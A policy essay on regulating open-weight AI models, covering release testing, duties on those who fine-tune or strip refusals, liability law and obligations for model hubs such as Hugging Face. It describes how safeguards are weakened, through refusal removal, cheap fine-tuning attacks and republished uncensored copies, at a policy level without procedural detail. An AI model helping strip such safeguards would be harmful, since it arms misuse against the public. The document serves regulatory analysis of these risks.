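OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and achieved 40% of that speed, the total was:

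2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This rough estimate is less than a third of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and about 3% of California's threshold for a frontier model. A testing duty limited to models above those thresholds would probably not have covered gpt-oss.

### Whether release should depend on the result

The dispute over open-weight models intensified in July 2026 after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the performance of leading American models at much lower cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation.

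Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, opposes prohibiting open weights and warns against "premature restrictions". More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Hugging Face. The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It does not mention mandatory testing, so a company could support both the letter and a duty to test.

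One of the letter's main arguments is that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Hugging Face's use of open-weight models to investigate the July break-in supports this. But defenders do not benefit equally in every field. In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, whereas developing and distributing a defence could take years. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Regulators could therefore allow a published model more ability in hacking than in biology, but they would need evidence on both.

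Outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models and develop better safeguards, as the letter also argues, but an improved safeguard does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. Amodei doubts that openness makes safeguards easier to develop overall. A developer could get some of the benefit of outside scrutiny by giving independent researchers access before publication, while it can still correct the model.

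A more difficult disagreement is over what evidence should justify a restriction. The letter favours protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". A worst-case test only predicts harm, and the prediction may be wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, and calls for safety assurances before powerful open-weight models are released. That argument is stronger for open models than for hosted ones, because a company can restrict a hosted model after the first incident. But it does not justify blocking a release on speculation alone, so the regulator should have to identify a dangerous ability that the altered model showed in testing.

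### Equal rules for open and closed models

Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposes mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The same rule could still be harder for open models to meet. A closed model might pass because its developer monitors users and blocks dangerous requests, whereas an open one would have to pass without those protections. This reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also benefit Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. An independent body should therefore set the standard and check the results.

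Companies that let customers fine-tune closed models should also test whether fine-tuning weakens the safeguards, even though they can watch for misuse and withdraw access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using only ten examples and spending less than 20 cents.

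The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that government restrictions could harm innovation and liberty by favouring one kind of AI over another. It points out that open models can be cheaper and easier to adapt, and can increase competition. These are good reasons to allow open models that pass a test and to exempt weak ones, but less persuasive reasons to publish a model already shown to be capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon.

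Testing adds proportionally more to the costs of smaller developers. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, training gpt-oss-120b cost about $4.2 million, and a $1 million test that imitates a well-funded attacker would add almost a quarter to that. Training the much larger model in the invented example would have cost about $300 million at the price implied by SB 1047, and the same test would add about 0.3%. A regulator could let smaller developers use a shared public testing service so that testing does not become a barrier to competition.

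Developers could also respond to a testing duty by keeping their weights closed. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes rewarding them for publishing. Leading American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats. Under the proposal, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule in return, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. This would give companies a reason to publish, but they might also press for an easy test.

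### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes argues that restricting access without an alternative could make AI less safe. People might use unauthorized tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies or choose providers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people were doing. He is especially concerned about countries that cannot train their own advanced models. According to research he cites, only 30 countries have public cloud facilities with specialized AI chips. Elsewhere, downloading and adapting a model may be the only practical way to build a local service.

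His evidence shows that people often evade restrictions. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. American authorities also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. But these cases concern workplace bans and export controls, and do not show what happens when a developer withholds one dangerous model while leaving many others available.

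The argument is stronger against a broad ban than against a release test. A hospital that cannot download any capable model because of a ban may well turn to an unregulated source. If a release test blocks only a few models, the hospital can choose one that passed. Gomes himself lists safety evaluations before release among the defences against people removing a model's safeguards, and wants to combine them with other measures, such as chips that can verify what software they run. Such chips would take years to replace existing ones and would raise questions about surveillance, so they are not an immediate substitute for testing.

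### Which standard a model should have to meet

A release test could measure absolute risk (what the altered model can do) or marginal risk (how much danger it adds to what is already available). OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss. SecureBio initially found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek's R1-0528, the strongest open model it had considered. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, and OpenAI found them competitive with its altered model. These earlier releases by other companies reduced the marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss.

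A law based only on marginal risk could therefore permit a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn against this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. But an absolute limit could stop a developer from publishing a model no more dangerous than one anybody can already download, which would burden the developer without preventing much harm.

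A combined rule could set an absolute limit and allow a narrow exception for models that add no meaningful capability to those already public. The developer would have to compare its altered model with altered versions of those public models, which OpenAI did not do. Regulators would also need to consider ease of use, since a model that runs on cheaper hardware could give more people the same capability.

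### The invented example and models out of reach

In the invented example, the duty would apply to the original developer but would affect all four of the other parties. Before publishing the weights, the developer could easily remove the model's refusals, as the anonymous person does, and compress the result, as the redistributor does. It could also fine-tune the model on harmless medical text to see whether a firm might weaken the refusals by accident, then publish a warning and suitable safety tests. If the altered model proved too dangerous, the developer would have to remove the dangerous capability or keep the weights private, which would prevent the medical firm as well as the anonymous person from obtaining them.

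The developer could not realistically imitate the funded laboratory, whose additional training used 40% as much compute as the original training. A safety margin might cover part of the improvement. If the laboratory's version were still dangerous, the regulator could not act directly against the laboratory under a law that applied only to the original developer. Williams and colleagues identify this as a major weakness of relying on upstream duties, though they expect such duties to be necessary.

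A new duty to test before release also would not remove any dangerous capabilities from models that are already public. A developer can still test an old model and warn people about what it finds, but it cannot recall the copies. Modifiers can keep building on old weights, as Cursor did when it used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5.

A duty on the original developer may also fail to reach developers outside the jurisdiction. The Manhattan Institute cites Hugging Face figures in which Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, so a duty that bound only American companies would not cover the most capable models available for misuse. A duty under EU law could apply to these models if their developers placed them on the European market.

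Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also be at risk. Without an international agreement, a country can stop its own developers from adding to the danger, but anyone refused a model there may be able to download a comparable one from abroad.

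## Duties on those who modify a model

Another option is to put duties on those who modify a model, because a law that binds only the original developer gives a regulator no power over the funded laboratory or the anonymous person in the invented example. Williams and colleagues would impose such duties only under two conditions. The modification must have raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or be likely enough to do so, and a duty on the modifier must meaningfully reduce that risk even though the original developer already has duties.

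Nobody can judge every uploaded model against that standard, so a law needs a trigger, meaning a fact about the modifier or the model that brings the duty into force. A good trigger would track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and apply to few people who pose no danger. None of the triggers that Williams and colleagues list meets all these criteria.

### What could trigger a duty

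The table shows how six possible triggers would apply to the four parties that worked on copies of the model. The thresholds are illustrative, and the medical firm is assumed to have 40 employees and the laboratory 300.

| Trigger | Medical firm | Funded laboratory | Anonymous person | Redistributor | Whom it misses or wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size: more than 250 employees | No | Yes | No | No | Misses the person who removed the refusals, but catches a large hospital group doing the same work as the firm |
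| Compute: more than 10% of the original training | No | Yes | No | No | Misses cheap removal of safeguards |
| Data: fine-tuning on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material | Possibly | Possibly | No | No | May catch clinical text about infections or poisoning |
| Capability: a clear gain on tests of dangerous skills | Probably not | Probably | No | No | Misses a model that knows no more than before but refuses less |
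| Safeguards: weaker refusals than the original | Possibly, by accident | Possibly | Yes | Only if the rule covers republishing | Catches accidents, unless the rule requires intent or knowledge |
| Purpose or output: made for a banned use | No | No | Only if made for that use | Only if the copy was made for that use | Misses general-purpose copies without refusals |

An organization's size is easy to check, and a large organization can better afford to comply, but Williams and colleagues consider size a poor guide to risk. A threshold based on compute or cost has the same weakness as the EU's one-third test, and a modifier can also stop training just below it.

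A rule based on the type of training data could apply to someone who trains a model on weapons-related biology, however little compute they use. But that material is hard to separate from ordinary biology. A hospital's notes on anthrax patients, for example, are clinical text that also describes the effects of a biological weapon.

A measured gain in capability is probably a good sign of some risks, but somebody has to run the tests, and can do so only after making the change. Williams and colleagues give "marked improvement on industry benchmarks" as one possible criterion, which could catch the medical firm just for improving the model's medical work, as it intended. A test of dangerous skills would avoid that mistake.

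Only the safeguards trigger is certain to cover the anonymous person. Williams and colleagues rate changes to safety features as a relatively good proxy for some risks and relatively easy to measure. The rating for ease of measurement seems optimistic for accidental changes, since tests of fine-tuned models often disagree. It is more convincing for deliberate removal, which usually changes a model's answers in obvious ways and which many modifiers advertise in the model's name.

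A trigger based on access to the weights or on the original model's compute would cover all four parties, because they all hold the weights and started from the same large model. A trigger based on how a modifier releases the model is more useful, because it would exempt the medical firm while its copy runs only inside hospitals but cover the two parties who post copies on a public hub. However, a rule that targets one form of release may encourage people to use another.

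### A test that combines several triggers

Williams and colleagues sketch a test that uses three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Has the modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, the duties apply.
3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the duties apply.

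For the third question, a regulator could name warning signs: the original developer warned against that kind of change, the new model is much better at tasks in a high-risk field, or the modifier used a great deal of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a very high compute figure, such as 10% of the threshold that brings original models under the law, which would be 10^25 FLOP in California and 10^24 in the EU. The funded laboratory's compute is far above both figures, while the medical firm's 10^21 FLOP is a thousandth of the lower one.

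A modifier that meets the test would have to register, describe the changes and state the model's purpose. It would also have to show either that the changes do not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has dealt with the risk, for instance by running the model only in a restricted environment. Modifiers could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model was harmless even without its safeguards. This exemption would reward developers for worst-case testing like OpenAI's on gpt-oss.

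In the hypothetical example, the test covers the laboratory and the anonymous person but not the medical firm, which is a better result than any single trigger gives. The test still has three weaknesses.

A duty on those who remove a model's safeguards does not cover a redistributor who only compresses a copy whose refusals someone else has already removed. A legislature could extend the duty to anyone who knowingly republishes such a copy. Because a few accounts make most of the compressed copies, that extension might matter more than the rule on the original removal.

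Limiting the duties to those who modify regulated models also leaves out a large share of the uncensored models on Hugging Face, because they descend from small models that no law on frontier developers covers. Williams and colleagues intend this, since they want duties on modifiers to reinforce the existing rules without extending them to new models. This is reasonable if small models are less dangerous, but under an American threshold it would also exempt derivatives of Kimi K2.5.

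Finally, a rule that covers only knowing changes gives a careless modifier a reason not to test. If the medical firm never tests its model's refusals, it cannot know that fine-tuning has weakened them. The simplest remedy is to require a small amount of testing from everyone who publishes a modified version of a regulated model.

### A light set of duties for the medical firm

Williams and colleagues list six types of duty for modifiers. One, internal policies, would cover matters such as copyright compliance. The table gives their examples for the other five, with a lighter version of each that the medical firm could meet.

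| Duty | Example in Williams and colleagues | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Register before modifying any model above a compute threshold | Put the firm's name and a contact address on the model's page |
| Documentation | Update the original developer's documents to cover the changes | Add one page naming the exact base model, the new data and the test results |
| Testing | Produce a safety case for the modified model | Run the same refusal test on the original and the modified version |
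| Safeguards | Add safeguards where the change has altered the original ones | Repair the refusals if they have clearly weakened, or don't publish the model |
| Incident reports | Monitor, record and report safety incidents to the original developer | Pass on any serious incident that the firm learns about |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one from scratch would heavily burden a company with 40 employees. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier might instead show that its version stays within the limits of the original developer's safety case. Similarly, they suggest that the modifier could add to the existing documentation instead of writing a new set.

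The refusal test is the most important part of the light version, and it need not be expensive. Suppose the original developer publishes 500 harmful requests with instructions for scoring the answers. The firm finds that the original model refuses 480 (96%) and its own version refuses 400 (80%). With 500 requests and refusal rates around 95%, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about three percentage points, so a 16-point drop is a real loss. With only 100 requests, chance could produce a difference of about six points, and the firm might miss a smaller decline.

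Testing both versions requires generating 1,000 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and two operations per parameter per token, the model with one trillion active parameters needs about 10^18 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute the firm used for fine-tuning. The firm could then add examples of refusals to its training data, or use one of the published repair methods, and run the test again. If the new version refused 470 requests (94%), the firm could publish it with both results on the page.

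One test would reveal the large accidental losses of safety that researchers have found after medical fine-tuning, though it would not prove that the model is safe. Any engineer able to fine-tune a model should be able to run it. As with the simplified building rules for small houses, the requirement is meant to be simple enough that people will follow it.

The light version depends on the original developer to supply the test, the scoring instructions and a clear version number for the base model. Williams and colleagues warn that a legislature may need to regulate original developers just so that modifiers can get the documents they need. Chae and colleagues add an argument for applying the documentation duty regardless of developer size. They see a need for mechanisms that enforce a minimum for every developer, because popular models do not have fuller safety documentation than others.

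The funded laboratory should do much more. It has changed the model so heavily that a refusal test would reveal little about new abilities. It therefore needs to test for dangerous capabilities and prepare its own safety case. The anonymous person could fulfil the first three light duties without making the copy any safer, as with California's reporting rule. Only the duty to repair the refusals or withhold the model would change the outcome.

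### Aircraft modifications and other industries

Regulators in other industries have long dealt with companies that modify someone else's product. Nobody can use an aircraft commercially in the United States or the EU without a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety rules. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a company that develops winglets, upturned wingtips that save fuel. The company must test and document how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, including parts it did not change.

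That matters for the medical firm, which would naturally test its clinical notes and overlook the refusals. Aviation rules also depend on the extent of the change. A change is minor if it doesn't appreciably affect characteristics such as weight, balance or structural strength. A major change needs approval, and a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate. Under similar rules for models, the medical firm would complete a short check, while the laboratory would start again with a full evaluation.

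Aircraft certification is designed for modifiers that have engineers, want the aircraft to fly safely and cannot sell their product without approval. It also depends on authorities being able to keep an uncertified aircraft on the ground. A laboratory that modifies a model fits most of this description. But if an anonymous person posts a modified model, nobody can stop people from using copies of it.

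The rules for medicines are similar. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show the American regulator that the generic has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original. In the EU and the UK, a company can make minor changes to a licensed drug by notifying the regulator, but needs approval before making a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. These rules depend on experts being able to agree when two products are equivalent. No comparable standard exists for language models, and the refusal test in the previous example covers only one aspect of their behaviour.

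Rules on explosives and food place duties on suppliers. Under an EU regulation, sellers of certain chemicals that can be made into bombs must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, see documents such as a licence and report suspicious transactions. This works because each bomb-maker has to get the chemical from somebody. With an open-weight model, however, one person who passes the check could give copies to everyone else. American makers of food additives must include adequate directions for use, but these depend on a buyer who reads the label and wants to make safe food. The medical firm would probably follow similar directions for a model.

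EU food law also requires each business to be able to identify whom it bought a product from and whom it sold it to, so officials can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. Someone who modifies a model knows which weights they downloaded and could realistically record this in a line of text, but if they post the result on a public hub, they cannot identify everyone who downloads it. A rule that required modifiers to record only their source would still let investigators trace a harmful copy to its base model, whose other derivatives might share the fault.

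In all these industries, a physical product must at some point pass through identifiable hands, which an anonymous upload need not do.

### Bans that ignore size

Some recent laws prohibit a type of product because of what it produces, regardless of the modifier's size or compute.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act, one on AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material and one on those that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Both prohibit placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*.

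The bans treat providers and users differently. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the rules if the system is intended to produce the banned material, or if its design or training makes that material a foreseeable and reproducible result and there are no reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent it. A user breaks the rules only by using the system to make the material.

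The regulation's introductory text lists refusal training and cleaning of training data among the possible preventive measures. Providers must allow for foreseeable ways of getting around their measures "without significant technical modification". For open weights, this phrase suggests that an original developer has to guard against clever prompts, but not against everyone who retrains the model. Responsibility for a retrained version would then fall on the person who supplies it. The introductory text does not specify whether a cheap fine-tune that removes a safeguard counts as significant. It does say that the corrective steps expected of a provider depend on how it distributed the system, such as through an open-source release.

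The EU bans apply regardless of size, but only to AI systems, and a bare set of weights on a hub may not count as one. The argument that a hobbyist's upload isn't commercial could also apply to the bans. The Act does not count people as users if they use a system for purely personal purposes, although making abuse material at home may be a crime under national law.

The UK has chosen a criminal offence with fewer gaps. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. The Act also bans possessing, supplying or offering such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence should cover model weights and even a small adapter. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director who agreed to it is guilty too.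 UK nationals and companies can face charges in England and Wales for what they do abroad.

The offence applies regardless of compute, revenue or commercial activity. Someone who supplies or possesses such a tool has a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. This would protect a redistributor who converts thousands of models automatically, unless a model's name or description revealed what it was. A person who made or adapted the tool doesn't have this defence.

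The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which contains the offence, received royal assent on 29 April 2026. Kingsley Napley (2026) says the Act takes effect on 29 June, but not every section came into force then. In August 2026, the official text still listed the offence as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force. The Act also targets "nudification tools", which make fake intimate images of adults. A government summary of the Act mentions making, adapting, supplying and offering these tools, but not possessing them.

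In the invented example, neither the EU bans nor the UK offence would normally apply to any of the four parties. The anonymous person removed a language model's refusals but did not adapt it to make abuse images. A prosecutor might argue that a model that will write instructions for an image generator facilitates the creation of such images, but would still have to show that the person adapted it for that use.

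The laws on child sexual abuse material are a poor template for some other dangers. That material has no legitimate use, and criminal law had defined it before AI could make it. Doctors and security engineers, however, need knowledge of viruses and software flaws. A ban on models "adapted for" making biological weapons would be sensible, but it would not cover a general-purpose model modified to refuse nothing, including requests about weapons.

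A closer fit would be a ban on publishing a regulated model after deliberately removing its safeguards against specified severe harms. The ban would need an exception for research. The EU regulation's introductory text gives some idea of how to write one, since it allows legitimate testing of whether a system can produce child sexual abuse material. A researcher could show the results to a hub or regulator without publishing the altered weights.

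### Liability for harm

Modifiers may also have to pay for harm they cause, whether or not a safety law covers them. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care to avoid injuring others or damaging their property. A claimant generally has to prove that the defendant failed to take that care and that the failure caused the harm.

Suppose the medical firm's fine-tuning makes the model confuse two drugs with similar names, and a patient receives the wrong one. The firm knew that hospitals would use the model for medical records, so it could have foreseen this kind of mistake. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that a modifier who adapts a model to one field may find it easier to foresee the risks than the original developer did. If a government had issued guidance on testing medical models, a court might also consider that guidance when deciding whether the firm had been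 careful.

Negligence has some advantages over detailed rules. It applies to everyone, can cover dangers that no legislator anticipated, and costs careful modifiers little because liability arises only after harm. But the claimant usually knows far less about the model than the company being sued. The original developer and the modifier may each blame the other, and a contract between them may shift the cost to one side. Williams and colleagues mention a presumption of responsibility as a possible reform. The modifier might then have to prove that its change did not cause the harm.

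Liability is weakest in the most dangerous cases. If a criminal attacks a hospital's computers using a model that someone modified anonymously, the victim has to find that person, show that the original model would have refused to help, and persuade a court that the modifier is still liable despite the criminal's own decision to attack. Even then, an individual could never pay for a large disaster. The laboratory that developed the original model is easier to find, but it too could go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone.

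The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes some claims easier. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume either the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, and certain damage to property and data. As adopted, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

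Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. There is no compute threshold. If product-safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial when it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. The medical firm's modification could meet this definition because it turned a general model into a medical product.

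Removing refusals fits less neatly. It increases a hazard, but any competent original developer will have foreseen this, so the anonymous person has the same kind of argument as under the Commission's guidelines.

A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is easy to prove if a mechanic replaces a car's brakes and the steering fails. But fine-tuning can change behaviour throughout a model, so a medical firm that fine-tunes a model might struggle to prove that its training did not contribute to a dangerous answer.

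The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects volunteers, and it would probably also protect the anonymous person and the redistributor if they charge nothing and their licence qualifies. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable for a defect in that product. The rule therefore puts pressure on businesses to choose their base models carefully, but it does little to discourage people from publishing dangerous models.

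### Number, anonymity, cost and expertise

The most common objection to regulating modifiers is that there are too many of them. Williams and colleagues cite Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models and grew from more than 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. If every modifier had to write a safety case, there might not be enough qualified people to write them, let alone enough officials to read them.

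This objection is strong against universal registration or approval, but weaker against the other options. Very few modifiers use enough compute to reach even a tenth of a legal threshold, and under a prohibition officials don't have to read anything until somebody reports a breach.

Anonymity is a harder problem, because a regulator cannot fine a person it cannot identify, and some of those it does identify will live in countries that won't help. A legal duty could still change the behaviour of people with something to lose, such as the business that commissioned an uncensored model from an established modifier. It would also mean that nobody who receives an anonymous copy could claim that publishing it was lawful. But duties on modifiers would not stop determined people from posting such models.

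Compliance costs proportionally more for small companies. Some might leave the market, which would strengthen the largest developers, and others might ignore the law if they thought nobody would enforce it. Williams and colleagues note that about half of the technology start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion in 2024 were AI-related. The best reply to the concern about cost is to match the duty to the modification, so that only the laboratory, which could afford 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training, has to pay for a full evaluation.

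Modifiers may also lack the knowledge to find or fix a problem. Williams and colleagues point out, however, that a modifier with the weights may be better able to identify and reduce risks than one who fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service. The medical firm can run any test it likes on both versions and change the weights again, but it lacks guidance on which tests to run. The original developer is in the best position to give that guidance.

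### Why Williams and colleagues put upstream duties first

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance for both modifiers and original developers. Modifiers would choose base models that come with technical documents and a way to report incidents. They would update those documents, avoid changes likely to increase risk, and assess any change they have doubts about before releasing it. Original developers would explain which changes are dangerous, recommend tests for modified models, and invest in safeguards that are harder to remove.

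Williams and colleagues want any rules for original developers to require them to consider how others might modify their models. They advise governments to wait and watch before imposing duties on modifiers. If modified models cause enough harm despite the guidance and the rules for original developers, the case for regulating some modifiers becomes stronger.

This order keeps the law narrow and begins with the companies that have the most money and knowledge. But several of the upstream duties don't work for open weights, so governments may need to regulate modifiers sooner for open models than for closed ones. Williams and colleagues published their recommendations in March 2025, before the growth in uncensored models that 10a Labs recorded later that year.

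Waiting for evidence of harm is also difficult in practice because reports of misuse seldom record whether anyone had modified the model. Williams and colleagues recommend investigating this. A broad duty on modifiers would be hard to justify with so little evidence. A narrow ban on publishing copies of regulated models with the safeguards deliberately removed needs less evidence, because it would place almost no burden on people who leave the safeguards alone.

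## Duties on model hubs, cloud providers and other intermediaries

A duty on those who modify models achieves little when nobody can find them. But most of their models pass through a much smaller number of intermediaries, the services that store or run models for other people. Regulators can usually find the companies behind these services and penalize them if they don't comply.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* gives an everyday parallel. American states set alcohol limits for drivers, but they also require bars to hold licences that they can lose. In many states a bar can also be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later harms someone. The rule makes sense because bar staff can see the customer. What an AI intermediary can see varies a great deal from one service to another.

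### What a model hub could check

The table lists five duties that a law could give to a hub.

| Duty | What the hub can observe | Main cost | Effect on a safety researcher | Effect on the medical firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a machine-readable record of the parent model | The uploader's claim, and weights that may confirm it | Checking doubtful claims | One more field to fill in | Must reveal its base model |
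| Require safety fields | Whether the uploader filled them in, but not whether the answers are true | Very little | Must describe any weakened safeguards | About a page of writing |
| Test models on upload | Answers to harmful requests | Computing and staff | Deliberately weakened models would fail | May learn that its refusals have weakened |
| Remove prohibited models | The reported page and its files | Trained reviewers and appeals | Could lose a model in the middle of a project | Small risk of a mistaken removal |
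| Remove copies of prohibited models | Exact copies easily, altered copies with more work | Searching stored files | Could lose a private copy too | None, unless it built on a prohibited copy |

A hub could refuse an upload until the uploader names the parent model or declares that there is none. It could also compare the uploaded weights with those of popular base models, so that anyone who lied would risk being caught. But the hub shouldn't rely on declarations alone to find prohibited models, because if it deleted every copy that named an uncensored parent, redistributors would soon stop naming the parent.

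Testing every upload would take relatively little computing. If 100,000 models with 8 billion parameters each arrived in a month, and each gave 500-token answers to 500 harmful requests, the tests would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating text uses chips inefficiently. If a chip achieved only 5% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the tests would take about 2,200 chip-hours and cost about $4,400 at $2 an hour. The real cost would be several times higher, because many uploads are larger, faulty or in unusual formats. If 1% of the uploads needed half an hour of human review, that would add 500 hours of work a month.

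The results of a refusal test would be harder to interpret. Many developers publish a version of their model from before safety training, and because it was never trained to refuse requests, it would score much like a copy whose refusals somebody had removed. To tell the two apart, the hub would need to compare each model with its parent, which is another reason to record parents reliably.

Altered copies are also hard to identify. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, identifies exact copies with very little effort, but any change to the file produces a different hash, so this method would miss the redistributor's compressed copy in the invented example. Comparing the weights could find that copy, but someone would still have to decide whether it had the prohibited feature.

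### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

Hugging Face's terms of service already let it remove any content at its sole discretion. Its content policy also requires people to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the rules. The policy bans non-consensual sexual content and private information published without permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Hugging Face assesses new machine-learning risks case by case, and uploaders can complain about its decisions.

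Hugging Face could therefore delete the anonymous person's copy without any new law. But it hosts thousands of models labelled as uncensored, so it doesn't seem to treat removing refusals as a violation in itself.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* explains that models are difficult to moderate because more capable ones can produce more kinds of harmful or unintended output. The company introduced a button for reporting models. It also considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

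A hub can restrict a model without deleting it. When someone uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was willing to leave it online if the uploader added warnings and disabled the features that let people try the model without technical skill. Those conditions would make the model harder for casual visitors to use but still let researchers study it.

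Hugging Face seems to rely heavily on outsiders to find violations. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Users organized on Discord to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that these users had re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face. A Hugging Face spokeswoman told Transformer that staff were always looking for content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they found. She did not answer when asked whether the company was searching for these models itself.

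The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that AI Forensics, a research organization, tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven produced fake nude images without the testers trying to get around any safeguards.

Broad discretion also leads to inconsistent decisions. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face had deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but still hosted similar models of Joe Biden. A legal duty to remove "dangerous" models would produce more such disputes unless the law defined the prohibited models precisely.

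### Whether the Digital Services Act covers a model hub

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives marketplaces, app stores, social networks and search engines as examples, but doesn't mention model hubs. But the Act's definitions are general. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, and an online platform also makes that information available to the public at their request. The model hub Hugging Face does both with model files, so it is probably an online platform.

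Hugging Face seems to accept this. In comments on the DSA's reporting rules, Hugging Face (2023) described itself as a platform hosting models and datasets, and it has named a contact point for national authorities. ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* reports that the company also promises to take part in out-of-court dispute settlement, which the DSA requires of online platforms but not of simple hosting services. Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reported that the Commission was examining the findings about the site and had pointed to the DSA and the AI Act. But no court appears to have decided whether the DSA covers a model hub.

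If the DSA applies, Hugging Face must let people report illegal content and must tell uploaders why when it removes their content. It can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and fails to act promptly. What counts as illegal depends on other EU and national laws. No EU law clearly prohibits publishing a language model without refusals, so the DSA would not normally require Hugging Face to remove the anonymous person's copy. If a legislature banned publishing such copies, Hugging Face would have to respond to reports about them.

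The DSA also prevents governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything that users upload. A duty to test every model might conflict with that rule, but a duty to look for copies of a model already found illegal would be easier to defend. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order the removal of identical copies of an illegal post and, within limits, of equivalent ones. It is unclear whether a compressed model counts as equivalent.

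Under the DSA, only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks. Platforms run by very small companies are also exempt from most other platform duties, so someone could upload a banned model to a hub with fewer obligations.

American law protects hubs more. Section 230, a federal statute, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, with exceptions that include federal crimes and copyright. Copyright already has a removal procedure. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face can disable a model after receiving a copyright notice and lets the uploader contest it. Congress could create a similar procedure for prohibited models.

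### Cloud and inference providers

A cloud provider rents out computers and knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but it normally doesn't know what they run. An inference provider runs a model and sells its outputs, so it knows which weights it has loaded and could read the requests.

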